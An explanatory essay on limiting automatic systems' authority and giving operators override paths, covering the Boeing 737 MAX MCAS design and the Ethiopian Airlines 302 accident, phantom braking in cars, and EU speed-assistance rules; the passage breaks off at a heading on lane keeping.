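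*Boeing 737 MAX Safe to Fly?* (Hampton and Daniels, 2021), an article in a safety engineers' newsletter, gives the 737's trim for level flight as around 5 units. That leaves about 5 degrees before the stabilizer reaches its nose-down stop. Suppose a sensor is stuck high and the pilot only taps the trim switch, which resets the original MCAS but barely moves the stabilizer back. At 2.5 degrees per command, the stabilizer reaches the stop on the second command, after about 24 seconds. At 0.6 degrees per command, it takes nine commands and about a minute. The smaller limit gives the crew more time, which might save them, but it doesn't prevent the stabilizer from reaching the stop.

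*Flawed Assumptions Pave a Path to Disaster* (2019), Satcom Guru's commentary on the accidents, argues that a malfunctioning MCAS had unlimited authority because it could activate repeatedly. This is right in practice, since the only remaining limit was the end of the stabilizer's travel.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing first assessed the danger of a faulty MCAS in late 2012, when its maximum authority was 0.6 degrees. According to KNKT, pilots in a motion simulator dealt with unwanted nose-down trim in a tightening turn and in level flight. Boeing considered two failures, MCAS running to 0.6 degrees and the trim running for three seconds. It rated both as Major, the second-lowest of four grades (Minor, Major, Hazardous and Catastrophic). A Major failure may reduce the crew's control or add to their workload.

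Later flight tests showed that MCAS had to move the stabilizer further at low speeds, where the stabilizer has less effect. In March 2016 Boeing raised the low-speed limit to 2.5 degrees. The high-speed limit rose only from 0.6 to 0.65 degrees.

Boeing reviewed the hazard ratings and kept them because it reasoned that a false activation was most dangerous at high speed, where the limit had barely changed. That reasoning is sensible for the moment when MCAS acts, but it leaves out the period afterward, when the stabilizer stays where MCAS left it and the aircraft speeds up with its nose down. Aerodynamic forces grow roughly with the square of the airspeed, so a stabilizer that MCAS moved at 200 knots pushes more than twice as hard at 300.

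Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 suggests that even one MCAS command could be too much. Hampton and Daniels report that after a single nine-second activation, the pilot needed to pull with about 90 pounds of force to keep the nose up. The certification rules allow a maximum of 75 pounds, and only briefly.

It is unclear whether anyone tried the larger movement in a simulator before the MAX entered service. One passage of KNKT's report says pilots evaluated the full low-speed command in Boeing's simulator and rated it Minor. Another says Boeing never simulated the 2.5-degree movement. Hampton and Daniels also write that Boeing did no further simulator testing of the hazard, but they drew on the accident reports, so this is not independent confirmation.

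Boeing told the FAA's flight test staff about the larger limit and updated one description of the system, but it did not update the safety assessment for the stabilizer, so the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known about the change.

### What three seconds covered

The three-second case comes from a general certification rule that an aircraft must remain controllable after its trim has run for three seconds at the normal rate. At MCAS's rate of 0.27 degrees per second, the trim would move 0.81 degrees in that time.

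The test of three seconds of stabilizer movement was demanding when MCAS could move the stabilizer by only 0.6 degrees, because a full command took just over two seconds. After the change, a full low-speed command was four times as large and took more than nine seconds. The test still used three seconds of movement, or 0.81 degrees, which was only about a third of the full command.

Boeing correctly judged the three-second case less severe than a full command, so it did not think the case needed a new simulator session at low speed. The assessment therefore depended on the full-command case, about which KNKT's report contradicts itself.

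Other accounts give slightly different figures. Bellamy (2019) quotes the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that examined the MAX's certification, as saying that Boeing allowed pilots four seconds to respond. In that time the stabilizer would move just over 1 degree, which Boeing expected pilots to counter without difficulty. The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, reported that Boeing and the FAA had considered pilots' reactions only at a stabilizer speed of 0.20 degrees per second. If so, the stabilizer would move 0.6 degrees in three seconds instead of 0.81. All of these movements are less than half of a full command.

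The assessment also left out repetition. KNKT found that Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated false activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would trim out each movement. Their conclusion follows from that assumption, under which *r* equals *a*.

On flight 610, the assumption held while the captain was flying but failed once the first officer took over and restored less trim than MCAS removed.

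### How the rating affected the sensor

The Major rating also determined how reliable the rest of the system had to be. A Major failure may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, but a Hazardous one only once in 10 million. The rating also exempted Boeing from two detailed studies, one tracing the consequences of each part's failure and the other working backward from a dangerous event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. KNKT believes the first study could have exposed MCAS's dependence on one sensor.

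KNKT estimated from the MAX fleet's short history that an angle-of-attack sensor fails about once in a million flight hours. That rate is acceptable for a failure classed as Major but ten times too high for one classed as Hazardous. However, the estimate is based on a single failure. Boeing counted 25 stick shaker activations, most of them due to angle-of-attack faults, in more than 240 million flight hours on all 737s. This is about one per 10 million hours, which is at the limit for a Hazardous failure, though the count would miss any fault that did not set off a stick shaker.

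So it is less certain than KNKT suggests that relying on one sensor would have failed the numerical test. The detailed studies might have mattered more, because they would have required someone to ask what MCAS would do if a false reading persisted.

### The limits on the redesigned MCAS

The redesign kept the maximum size of a single command and added the two missing limits:

| Limit | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
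|---|---|---|
| Size of one command | Up to 2.5 degrees | Up to 2.5 degrees |
| Number of commands | A new one after each use of the trim switch, while the reading stayed high | One for each high-angle event |
| Cumulative effect | No limit except the stabilizer's own stop | MCAS turns off while the column can still hold level flight |

A high-angle event begins when the angle-of-attack reading rises above the threshold and ends when it falls well below it. The FAA explains that the trim switch now pauses MCAS without resetting it. If the angle keeps rising after the pilot releases the switch, MCAS may continue, but its movements during the event can't add up to more than one full command. Once the angle has fallen, MCAS removes the nose-down trim it added but leaves any change the pilot made.

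If both vanes give the same false high reading, comparing them does not turn MCAS off. MCAS then trims from 5 units to 2.5 and stops there, no matter how often the pilot taps the switch.

The limit of one command per event still depends on the sensors, because their readings determine what counts as an event. A false reading that repeatedly crosses the threshold could trigger MCAS many times. This would normally do little harm, since MCAS undoes its own trim between events, but the trim could accumulate if something interrupted this reversal.

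To enforce the cumulative limit, the computer compares the stabilizer's current position with its position when MCAS first activated. If the difference gets too large, MCAS and the speed trim function automatically turn off for the rest of the flight. The starting position resets only after a minute on autopilot or five minutes of manual flight below the threshold, which gives the crew time to trim the aircraft properly. The FAA does not expect MCAS ever to reach this limit.

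### A limit based on what the pilot can still do

According to the FAA, the cumulative limit must stop MCAS while the crew can still keep the aircraft level with the column alone, without using the trim switch or the cutout switches.

Whether the crew can recover depends on how much control they have left, and a fixed number of degrees would be a poor measure of that. Two degrees of nose-down trim may be easy to hold at one speed and exhausting at another. A fixed number would be easier to write down and check, but a limit based on the crew's remaining control also works when movements add up in a way that nobody foresaw, as they did with the original MCAS.

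This limit is also much more dependable than one that requires a correct diagnosis, because it relies on the first thing pilots do. They only have to notice that the nose is dropping and pull on the column, whereas to use the cutout switches they have to recognize that the trim is the problem and remember the procedure. KNKT found that both Lion Air crews pulled back on the column within two or three seconds, although one took almost four minutes to find the cutout switches and the other never used them.

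Pulling the column is enough only if the pilot can keep doing it. The certification rules limit a prolonged pull to 10 pounds, so a force that is acceptable for a few seconds may be far too high for the rest of a flight.

### Hard and soft protection

Some backstops restrict the pilot's own commands, for example by preventing the pilot from rolling too steeply or raising the nose until the wing stalls. The pilot cannot exceed the limit under **hard protection**, but can overpower it under **soft protection** by pushing or pulling harder.

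Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners have hard protection in normal law, the usual mode of their flight control computers. A pilot who holds the stick fully to one side can bank no further than 67 degrees. The Boeing 777 has soft protection. Beyond about 35 degrees of bank, its control wheel pushes back, but a pilot who applies enough force can keep rolling.

The best argument for hard protection is that limits are hard to judge in an emergency. A crew that sees a mountain ahead needs to climb as steeply as the aircraft can. With hard protection, they can pull the stick all the way back and let the computer keep the wing just short of a stall. With soft protection, they have to judge how hard they can pull without stalling, and they may be too frightened to do this well. Pilots seldom have a good reason to exceed such a limit, but they can easily exceed it by accident.

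The best argument for soft protection is that the computer can be wrong about where the limit is. If two of an aircraft's three vanes freeze at the same angle, the computer may reject the only correct reading. As the aircraft speeds up, the computer could wrongly calculate that a stall is near and lower the nose while the pilot is pulling fully back. Airbus's computers drop some of the hard limits when they detect certain faults, but they may not detect a fault when two vanes give matching readings. With soft protection, the pilot would find the controls heavy but could still fly the aircraft.

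In *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes*, Curran, Kennings and Shin (2024) reject any fixed rule giving priority to the human or the machine. They argue that either default can be catastrophic, partly because an automatic controller may receive incorrect data from its sensors. This objection to both designs is fair, but a system that chooses between pilot and computer case by case must also choose correctly, possibly using the same faulty sensors.

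Hard protection therefore makes most sense where a false limit is very unlikely or the pilot can quickly turn the protection off. Soft protection is safer where one bad reading could move the limit.

A pilot must also be strong enough to override a soft protection. MCAS was soft by this definition, because a pilot could overcome any single command with the trim switch, and Boeing's tests had found that pulling the control column was also enough. By the end of flight 610, the first officer was pulling with 103 pounds of force and the aircraft was still descending. A designer who relies on the operator to overpower the machine needs to specify the maximum force this can take, as European rules do for lane-keeping systems that steer.

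### Limits on automatic braking

An automatic braking system can limit how hard and how long the vehicle brakes, and how much speed it loses. The speed lost is the deceleration multiplied by the duration. For example, braking at 3 meters per second squared for three quarters of a second slows the vehicle by about 5 mph.

The speed lost matters most to the traffic behind. Suppose the following driver starts at the same speed and brakes exactly as the vehicle ahead did, but *t* seconds later. If the vehicle ahead loses speed Δ*v*, the gap between them shrinks by Δ*v* × *t*. With a delay of two seconds, the figures are:

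| Speed lost by the vehicle ahead | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|
| 5 mph | 4.5 meters |
| 20 mph | 18 meters |
| 40 mph | 36 meters |
| 65 mph, to a stop | 58 meters |

How hard a vehicle brakes matters when the one behind can't match it. If the vehicle ahead brakes at 8 meters per second squared and the one behind manages only 5, the gap between them shrinks by an extra 20 centimeters when both slow by 5 mph, and by an extra 32 meters when both stop from 65 mph.

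The false-activation tests in the American standard limit how hard a car may brake but not for how long, so a car that braked at 0.2 g for five seconds would lose 22 mph and still pass.

Daimler told NHTSA that most false activations in its trucks slow the truck by only 5 mph, yet 24 of the 347 reports involve a crash. Losing 5 mph should cause a crash only if somebody is following very closely or reacts badly.

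The crashes therefore probably came from longer or harder braking. If the software had been unable to cut speed by more than 5 mph without further evidence of an obstacle, a brief error would have slowed the car by 5 mph at most.

Daimler could not simply have limited all automatic braking to a 5 mph reduction in speed. A truck that slows from 65 mph to 60 before hitting stopped traffic still has 85% of its original kinetic energy. MCAS can turn off at its limit because the aircraft is safe without it, but emergency braking sometimes has to stop the vehicle.

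One solution is to give the system more authority as the evidence gets stronger. The vehicle could brake gently at first, then check again that the obstacle is there before it brakes hard. A car approaching a stopped vehicle at 80 km/h needs 31 meters to stop with full braking at 8 meters per second squared. If it first brakes at 3 meters per second squared for three quarters of a second and then brakes fully, it needs 41 meters, so it has to start nearly half a second earlier.

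A car that starts braking earlier acts on weaker evidence, so it will probably brake falsely more often. But if the supposed obstacle is a shadow that disappears in the next few camera images, the car loses only 5 mph. Staged braking helps much less with a persistent error, such as a bridge that still looks like a stopped truck as the car gets closer.

A cap on the gentle stage would also need to limit repetition. Four activations in quick succession, each cutting speed by 5 mph, would slow the car by 20 mph, just as repeated MCAS commands added up. The system could limit the total speed lost per minute unless it had strong evidence of an obstacle. It could also turn itself off after several false activations, as MCAS now does at its limit, but the driver would need to know that this left the car without automatic protection for the rest of the journey.

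The FAA's test of what the pilot can still do has no exact equivalent on the road, because the person in danger may be the driver behind, who cannot control the braking car. The closest would be to limit false braking to what that driver can respond to in time. With a two-second delay and equally good brakes, a driver 40 meters behind can cope with a sudden drop in speed of about 45 mph. At 15 meters, the limit is about 17 mph. A car with a rear-facing sensor could adjust its braking to the actual gap. Without one, the limit has to be based on a typical gap, which will allow too much braking for anyone following more closely.

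## Override paths that held and override paths that failed

A tight limit on the machine's authority reduces the harm from a false activation, but the operator still needs a way to stop the machine and a way to undo what it has done. On the 737 MAX, the switches that stopped MCAS for good also disabled the easiest way of reversing its effects. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used those switches, but then could not move the stabilizer back by hand.

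### Four ways to oppose MCAS

| Control | What it did | What it did not do |
|---|---|---|
| Control column | Moved the elevator, which raised the nose | Stop the stabilizer from moving |
| Thumb switches on the control wheels | Stopped MCAS and drove the stabilizer back with the electric motor | Keep MCAS off for more than five seconds after release |
| Cutout switches on the center console | Disconnected the motor, so MCAS could not move the stabilizer | Return the stabilizer to where it had been |
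| Hand-turned trim wheel | Moved the stabilizer without the motor | Turn easily when the air was pressing hard on the tail |

The US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that the cutout switches disconnected the pilots' thumb switches along with the automatic commands. On earlier 737s, the two cutout switches had separate functions, so a crew could turn off the automatic trim and keep the thumb switches. On the MAX, both switches turned off all electric trim, according to the Wikipedia article *Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302*. The older arrangement would probably have worked much better in an MCAS failure.

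Extending the flaps would also have stopped MCAS, but pilots were unlikely to do this on purpose. The FAA's emergency order after the Lion Air crash omitted the fact that MCAS acts only with the flaps up. The Ethiopian final report criticizes this omission in a passage quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*.

When a pilot pulls the column back, a switch linked to it cuts automatic nose-down trim commands from systems other than MCAS. According to the FAA's review, when MCAS activated, the flight control computer sent an extra signal called MCAS Engage, which bypassed the switch and made the trim motor run at its faster speed.

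Boeing needed the bypass because pilots may pull on the column in two situations that require opposite responses from MCAS. A pilot who is pulling toward a stall needs MCAS to push the nose down, while a pilot whose aircraft is diving because of a false reading needs MCAS to stop. The column is in the same position in both cases, and the angle-of-attack reading that would distinguish them had failed.

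Pulling the column does not stop the redesigned MCAS either. Boeing added a software copy of the column switches in case a mechanical one fails, but exempted MCAS's nose-down commands from it. The limits on MCAS now protect the pilot by leaving the column enough power to hold the aircraft level.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019 with 157 people aboard. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that the captain had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX. The first officer had 361 hours in total.

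The times below are in UTC and come mostly from the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau of Ethiopia's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019). The aircraft took off at about 05:38 with the trim at 5.6 units. At 05:38:44, just after liftoff, the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees in less than a second, while the right one stayed near 15. The captain's stick shaker started and ran for almost the whole flight.

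The captain tried three times to engage the autopilot and succeeded at 05:39:22. It stayed on for 33 seconds, during which the crew began to retract the flaps. MCAS cannot act while the autopilot is on, but it acted five seconds after the autopilot disengaged. The column forces in this table come from the final report, as AeroInside quotes it:

| Time | Event | Trim afterwards | Captain's pull |
|---|---|---|---|
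| 05:40:00 | MCAS, 9 seconds | 2.1 units | 100 to 125 lb |
| 05:40:12 | Captain's thumb switch, about 2 seconds | 2.4 units | |
| 05:40:20 | MCAS | 0.4 units | |
| 05:40:28 | Captain's thumb switch, 9 seconds | 2.3 units | |
| 05:40:35 | First officer calls for cutout, then moves the switches | 2.3 units | 80 lb |
| 05:40:41 | MCAS command with the motor disconnected | 2.3 units | about 100 lb |
| 05:43:11 | Electric trim restored, two 1-second presses | 2.3 units, up from 2.1 | about 100 lb |
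| 5 seconds later | MCAS | 1.0 unit | |

The cutout switches worked, and the stabilizer did not move when MCAS issued its third command. But the crew had used them while the stabilizer was still about 2.7 units from where it needed to be. The captain's nine-second press of the trim switch had moved it by about 0.2 units per second. At that rate, another 13 seconds would have put the aircraft back in trim, and MCAS could not have interfered while he held the switch down. After he released it, the crew would have had five seconds to use the cutout switches before MCAS could activate again.

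With the motor disconnected, the pilots had to pull to hold the nose up. The captain applied 90 to 110 pounds of force, and the aircraft tended to climb when both pilots pulled and descend when only one did. The engines stayed at takeoff power. The aircraft was flying at 332 knots when the crew used the cutout switches, and the overspeed warning, which triggers above 340 knots, sounded at 05:41:20.

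The captain asked the first officer to try the trim wheel. After four seconds of effort, audible on the cockpit recording, the first officer reported that it wasn't working.

The crew kept climbing toward 14,000 feet, the minimum safe altitude in the area. Just below that altitude, at 367 knots, the captain said the pitch was not enough, and the recorder picked up a sound like the cutout switches returning to normal. Moving them back broke the FAA's instruction to leave them off for the rest of the flight. But the captain had good reason to want the trim motor back, because investigators later tried to land a simulator with the trim stuck in that position and failed.

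Restoring the motor also restored MCAS. The captain pressed the thumb switch only twice, for a second each time. The trim rose slightly, so the motor could still move the stabilizer at that speed, and a long press might have saved the aircraft. MCAS then trimmed nose-down again, and the aircraft hit the ground about 32 seconds after the two presses, killing everyone on board.

### Why the wheel would not turn

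The trim wheel turns a long screw in the tail that raises or lowers the front edge of the stabilizer. Fifteen turns of the wheel move the stabilizer by one unit, so correcting an error of 2.7 units takes about 40 turns.

The wheel gets harder to turn as the plane flies faster, because the force of the air grows with the square of the airspeed. That force is about 2.4 times as strong at 340 knots as at 220.

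The trim wheel becomes even harder to turn as the pilot pulls harder on the column to keep the nose up. Pulling the column tilts the elevator so that the air pushes the rear of the tail down. Because the stabilizer pivots near its rear, this tends to lever its front edge up. To correct nose-down trim, the pilot has to use the wheel to bring that edge down, against this force.

Pilots can reduce the load on the trim wheel by briefly relaxing their pull on the control column and letting the nose drop. They turn the wheel while it is lighter, then pull up and repeat. Some call this the roller coaster method, and the plane loses altitude on every cycle. Flight 302 was only about 1,900 feet above the ground shortly after the cutout, and its crew had 40 turns to make.

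Ethiopia's investigators tested the manual trim wheel in a full flight simulator and on a Boeing test rig. While a pilot pulled the column, they found it extremely difficult to make even one complete turn of the wheel, at both 220 and 340 knots. They concluded that the pull on the column, not the airspeed, had made the wheel so hard to turn.

Their test does not support the second half of that conclusion. If the wheel is already too heavy for a person to turn at 220 knots, more speed can't change that result, but it still makes the wheel heavier. The test suggests that slowing down alone would not have been enough. At 340 knots, the rig could reproduce a trim error of only 1.5 units, so the wheel on flight 302 was probably heavier than anything the investigators felt in the test.

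### What the investigators dispute

The Ethiopian final report, published in December 2022, names repeated MCAS activation from a false sensor reading as the probable cause. Its contributing factors concern Boeing's design, safety assessment and training material. The NTSB and France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, took part in the investigation and agree with its finding on MCAS, but say the report neglects the crew's actions. Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments* says the two agencies published their comments themselves because the Ethiopian report linked only to older versions.

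Nobody disputes the main sequence of events. A false left angle-of-attack reading triggered MCAS, and the engines stayed at takeoff power. The crew used the cutout switches but could not turn the trim wheel, and MCAS acted again once the trim motor had power. The disagreements are about what the crew should have done.

**Electric trim.** The NTSB lists inadequate use of the thumb switches as a cause of the accident. The flight data strongly support this, since the captain pressed the switch for two seconds after a nine-second MCAS command. In response, the Ethiopian report says that pilots are used to pressing the switch for two or three seconds. It adds that the bulletin Boeing issued after the Lion Air crash mentioned trimming before cutout only in a note, while the checklist and the crew's training went straight from cutout to the hand wheel. This explains the crew's choice well but doesn't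 contradict the NTSB, because the better option, trimming with the switches before cutout, was still available.

The draft Ethiopian report also questioned whether the electric trim worked properly. The NTSB responds that the recorded data are inconsistent with any trim failure. The trim moved steadily during the captain's nine-second press, which supports the NTSB's view.

The NTSB says the aircraft would have remained controllable if the crew had reduced thrust and trimmed properly. The BEA likewise argues, as FlightGlobal reports, that excessive speed made manual control extremely difficult. The physics supports both agencies, but the Ethiopian report shows why the crew might not have touched the throttles. The false reading stopped the automatic throttle from reducing power, and the crew got no warning of this. It also made the captain's display mark the speed as dangerously low, although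 the number beside the marking was rising. With a stall warning also shaking the control column, the pilots had little reason to think of reducing power.

The BEA concentrates on the 75 seconds between the stick shaker and the first MCAS command. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, the crew should have responded to the stick shaker by disconnecting the autopilot and the automatic throttle. Doing so would have given them control of the thrust before MCAS acted. Instead, the captain kept trying to engage the autopilot. The bulletin described a failure that occurs "during manual flight only", and the Ethiopian report suggests the captain may have taken this to mean that the autopilot would make it go away. This is plausible, but nobody can confirm it.

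The airline distributed the bulletin through its electronic document system, which the BEA says could not show whether pilots had read and understood it. The first officer called for the cutout switches within about 35 seconds of the first MCAS command, so at least one pilot seems to have known the bulletin's central instruction. The recordings contain less evidence that either pilot knew how important it was to trim before using the switches.

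The Ethiopian report attributes the sensor failure to an electrical fault that cut power to the sensor's heater. The NTSB (2023) found that something, most likely a bird, had knocked the vane off. The evidence favors a bird strike, because a vane that lost only its heat would not swing to 74.5 degrees in less than a second, and the preliminary report shows that the heater signal changed about six seconds after the angle did. Searchers found no bird remains, but they looked eight days later and did not search the area the aircraft was flying over when the reading failed.

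The NTSB also says the published cockpit transcript omits key statements, so claims about what the pilots were thinking are less reliable than claims based on the flight data.

The NTSB is probably right that the crew could have recovered, and the Ethiopian report is wrong to call MCAS's activation "unrecoverable", since an earlier Lion Air crew landed safely after the same kind of failure. But even if recovery was possible, a typical crew might not have managed it, and Boeing and the FAA had relied on assumptions about how such a crew would respond.

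### The assumed pilot

The NTSB's 2019 report lists four assumptions that Boeing used when it assessed a faulty MCAS:

- Pilots would readily recognize the problem and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would immediately trim away any extra force on the column.
- Trained crews would follow the emergency steps they had memorized.

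The three-second response time in FAA guidance is reasonable for pulling the column, but MCAS was designed to keep trimming through a pull. On flight 302, the captain was already pulling the column while the first MCAS command was running, but the crew first pressed the thumb switch 12 seconds after the command began and used the cutout after about 35 seconds.

The third assumption, reflected in an FAA flight test guide, was that high column forces after a failure would be brief because the pilot would trim them away at once. Assessors who rely on this assumption have no reason to check whether a crew can sustain those forces. The captain of flight 302 pulled with roughly 100 pounds for about two and a half minutes.

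The NTSB was mainly concerned about the alerts missing from Boeing's simulator tests, and it did not recommend replacing three seconds with a longer time. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) quotes the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as saying that the crews did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA had assumed.

The board made seven recommendations to the FAA. The agency should have Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account all the alerts that could accompany a failure, and have other manufacturers do the same for any airliner whose assessment assumed an immediate and correct pilot response. It should tell foreign regulators about the problem, develop tested methods for checking such assumptions, and write those methods into its rules. It should also set standards for systems that show pilots which of several alerts to deal with first, and then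 require those systems on airliners.

The FAA went further for the MAX's stabilizer system, requiring that safe flight after any foreseeable failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. This is much better than requiring a longer response time, because any fixed time will be too short for some crews.

Boeing and the FAA also found a very unlikely computer fault, unrelated to the angle-of-attack sensors, that would have required pilots to act promptly. Because of this, the two flight control computers now check each other's trim commands. They block a faulty command after one second, during which the stabilizer would move about 0.27 degrees at MCAS's trim rate.

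The FAA also had airline pilots fly failures in a simulator, including a vane that broke off just after the nose began to lift for takeoff. Four crews took part. Even if all four had responded perfectly, the 95% confidence limit on the failure rate would still be as high as 53%. A test this small can reveal a confusing design, but it can't show that nearly every crew will respond correctly.

The FAA required tests of the trim wheel. Boeing calculated the forces needed to turn it with a simulator that it had checked against flight tests, and measured how hard pilots could turn a mockup of the wheels. The FAA also flew its own tests and concluded that pilots could trim by hand well enough to land after even the most critical failures in the safety analysis, and that the forces met the requirements up to the maximum operating speed.

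These results don't contradict the Ethiopian ones, because the redesign makes it much less likely that a crew will have to correct a trim error as large as flight 302's by hand. The FAA gives no figures for the forces in its summary, so the margin is hard to judge. According to the summary, existing guidance did not cover trim wheel forces, so Boeing used criteria from the European regulator. The checklist had relied on the wheel as the last resort without a specific standard for how hard it could be to turn.

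### Overriding a car with the pedals or steering

Drivers usually have an easier override path. NHTSA found that when Tesla's cruise control braked unnecessarily, drivers typically pressed the accelerator to cancel the braking. The accelerator works well as an override because a driver whose car is slowing too much will press it anyway, without needing to know which system is braking or remember a procedure.

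The driver's override is less effective when the car brakes hard. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond, a car braking at 3 meters per second squared has already slowed by 10 mph. At 8 meters per second squared, it has slowed by 27 mph. The override then prevents a complete stop, but the car behind has already been exposed to much of the danger.

The accelerator is also harder to interpret for emergency braking than for cruise control. With cruise control on, the driver's foot is usually off the pedal, so pressing it clearly means "go faster". Without cruise control, the driver's foot is usually already on the pedal, even if the driver is looking at a phone while approaching a stopped truck. The system can't treat steady pressure as an override, because then it would never brake for the drivers who need it most.

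A sudden, hard press on the accelerator is better evidence that the driver wants to continue, but a driver who panics and hits the wrong pedal produces the same signal. As with MCAS and the control column, the system has to infer intent from a movement that can have two opposite meanings. Requiring a harder press protects more of the drivers who make pedal errors but makes phantom braking more difficult to override.

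Steering is useful evidence in a real emergency, because a driver who turns sharply has probably seen the obstacle and is going around it. But steering is a poor way to stop phantom braking, because there is nothing to steer around and a swerve at highway speed may be more dangerous than the braking.

### Should drivers be able to switch it off?

Unlike the accelerator, an off switch prevents future interventions, including correct ones. Turning off a car's emergency braking still leaves the driver with a fully working brake pedal, whereas the MAX's cutout switches also disabled the pilot's own electric trim.

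The American standard for automatic emergency braking restricts when a car may let its driver turn the system off. In 2023, NHTSA proposed requiring cars to brake automatically at any forward speed above 10 km/h when a collision is imminent, which a car can't do while the system is off.

The best reason for the restriction is that a driver who turns the system off to avoid the annoyance of phantom braking also puts pedestrians at risk. NHTSA notes that automatic braking for pedestrians protects people outside the car. Drivers are also likely to underestimate the benefit, since they will remember several false activations and may never have needed a correct one.

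The case for an off switch is strongest when a particular car is faulty. Virginie Banette, the French driver whose Dacia kept braking unexpectedly, turns the system off before every journey. Without a switch, she would have to stop using the car or accept that it might brake at any moment. Pressing the accelerator is a weak substitute if the car brakes hard, and a driver may not be able to get the fault repaired if the dealer can't reproduce it.

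The risk added by turning off automatic braking depends on how long it stays off. Suppose again that one car in 200 would run into the vehicle ahead each year without automatic braking, and that the system prevents half of those crashes. Turning it off for a week while waiting for a repair adds about a 1 in 21,000 chance of a crash, while leaving it off for ten years adds about a 1 in 40 chance.

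A switch that resets whenever the car starts would therefore keep most of the benefit. It would not stop a driver like Banette, who is willing to press it every time, but it would protect drivers who turn the system off once and forget. A regulator could reasonably allow such a switch as long as false activations are common enough to give some drivers good reason to use it.

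## European speed and lane-keeping mandates with driver override

European law already requires that drivers be able to switch off emergency braking and some other systems, which must turn back on whenever the car starts. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), known as the General Safety Regulation, requires manufacturers to fit two other systems that respond to a driver's mistakes. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) detects the speed limit and warns the driver or restrains the car when it goes faster. An emergency lane-keeping system (ELKS) warns the driver and steers the car back when it leaves its lane unintentionally.

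Each requirement started with newly approved models and reached all new vehicles two years later:

| System | Vehicles | New models from | All new vehicles from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISA | Cars, vans, buses and trucks | 6 July 2022 | 7 July 2024 |
| Lane keeping | Cars and vans | 6 July 2022 | 7 July 2024 |
| Lane keeping | Cars and vans with hydraulic power steering | 7 July 2024 | 7 July 2026 |

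The United Kingdom opted out of the ISA requirement except in Northern Ireland, but most British cars would probably have the system anyway, according to Highways News' *Cars will “slow down if drivers are speeding” under EU safety tech*.

Under the Regulation, ISA must not prevent a driver from exceeding the detected limit, and the driver must be able to override lane keeping.

### How a car works out the speed limit

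The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical rules for ISA. It allows a car to find the speed limit with a camera that reads road signs, an electronic map, or both. A camera can read temporary roadworks signs that no map includes, and a map can supply the limit when a truck hides the sign.

The car must recognize every sign that shows a number and determine the new limit within two seconds of passing it. One test checks that the car responds to temporary signs, so a stored map alone is not enough. Some signs lower the limit without showing a number, as town-name signs do in many European countries, so the software has to work out which country the car is in.

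These requirements apply only when the sign is undamaged, uncovered and in clear view for at least a second, and there is no blinding sun, fog, heavy rain or snow. ISA also doesn't have to account for national limits that depend on the weather, the time of day or whether the car is towing a trailer. On a French motorway, where rain lowers the limit from 130 km/h to 110, the car may keep displaying 130.

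Before approval, the car also has to pass a test drive on public roads. It must identify the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the distance overall, and for at least 80% on each of urban, non-urban and motorway roads. The manufacturer has to maintain this reliability for 14 years, but is only required to provide free map updates for the first seven. Some owners will probably not pay for later updates.

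When the car can't determine the speed limit, it must indicate this to the driver. It may still show an assumed limit, but only with a question mark beside it.

### From a warning sound to speed control

Manufacturers can choose among four kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | What happens above the detected limit | When it starts | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light and sound | A symbol flashes, then the car beeps or speaks | Light within 1.5 seconds, sound after 3 to 6 | Sound: 5 seconds |
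| Light and pedal | A symbol flashes, then the accelerator vibrates or pushes back | Light within 1.5 seconds, pedal after 3 to 6 | Pedal: 12 seconds |
| Pedal alone | The accelerator pushes back | Within 1.5 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Speed control | The car reduces its own speed to the limit | Within 1.5 seconds | Until the driver overrides it |

Only speed control is an automatic override. The others are warnings, so a misread sign costs the driver a few seconds of annoyance.

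The sound starts after six seconds if the car is barely over the limit and sooner at higher speeds, down to three seconds if it is at least 30% over. A driver who then holds a steady speed hears it for at most five seconds. The system doesn't warn again until something changes, such as the car dropping below the limit or entering a zone with a lower limit. The delegated regulation caps the duration to limit annoyance, but the cap also makes the warning easy for a habitual speeder to ignore.

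Speed control works by cutting engine power. In cars and vans it may also use the brakes, but it must not decelerate the vehicle at more than 3 meters per second squared. Even so, a misread sign could be dangerous. If a car traveling at 130 km/h on a motorway misreads the limit as 80 km/h, it could lose 50 km/h in under five seconds. A driver behind who responds two seconds late would end up 28 meters closer. Cutting power without braking would slow the car more gently.

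The driver overrides speed control by pressing the accelerator harder or deeper. Manufacturers may not require the driver to floor the pedal, which is sensible because a driver shouldn't have to demand full power to hold a steady speed. After an override, speed control stays suspended until the car falls back to the limit, the driver releases the pedal for more than six seconds, or the detected limit drops.

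A driver's override ends when the system detects a lower speed limit, so one misread sign can cancel it. The rules prohibit speed control from slowing the car abruptly when it resumes after the driver releases the pedal. They include no matching requirement for when it resumes because of a lower limit, though the general cap on deceleration still applies.

When cruise control is on, a driver whose foot is off the accelerator can't feel it push back, so the car must either slow down automatically or give a light and a sound. Even a car that normally only warns the driver may therefore slow down in cruise control if it misreads a sign.

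The driver can switch off all of intelligent speed assistance (ISA), or only its warnings or its speed control. The rules set no minimum number of steps, so a single button is enough. A light stays on while the whole system is off, and ISA comes back on the next time the vehicle starts.

### How lane keeping decides to steer

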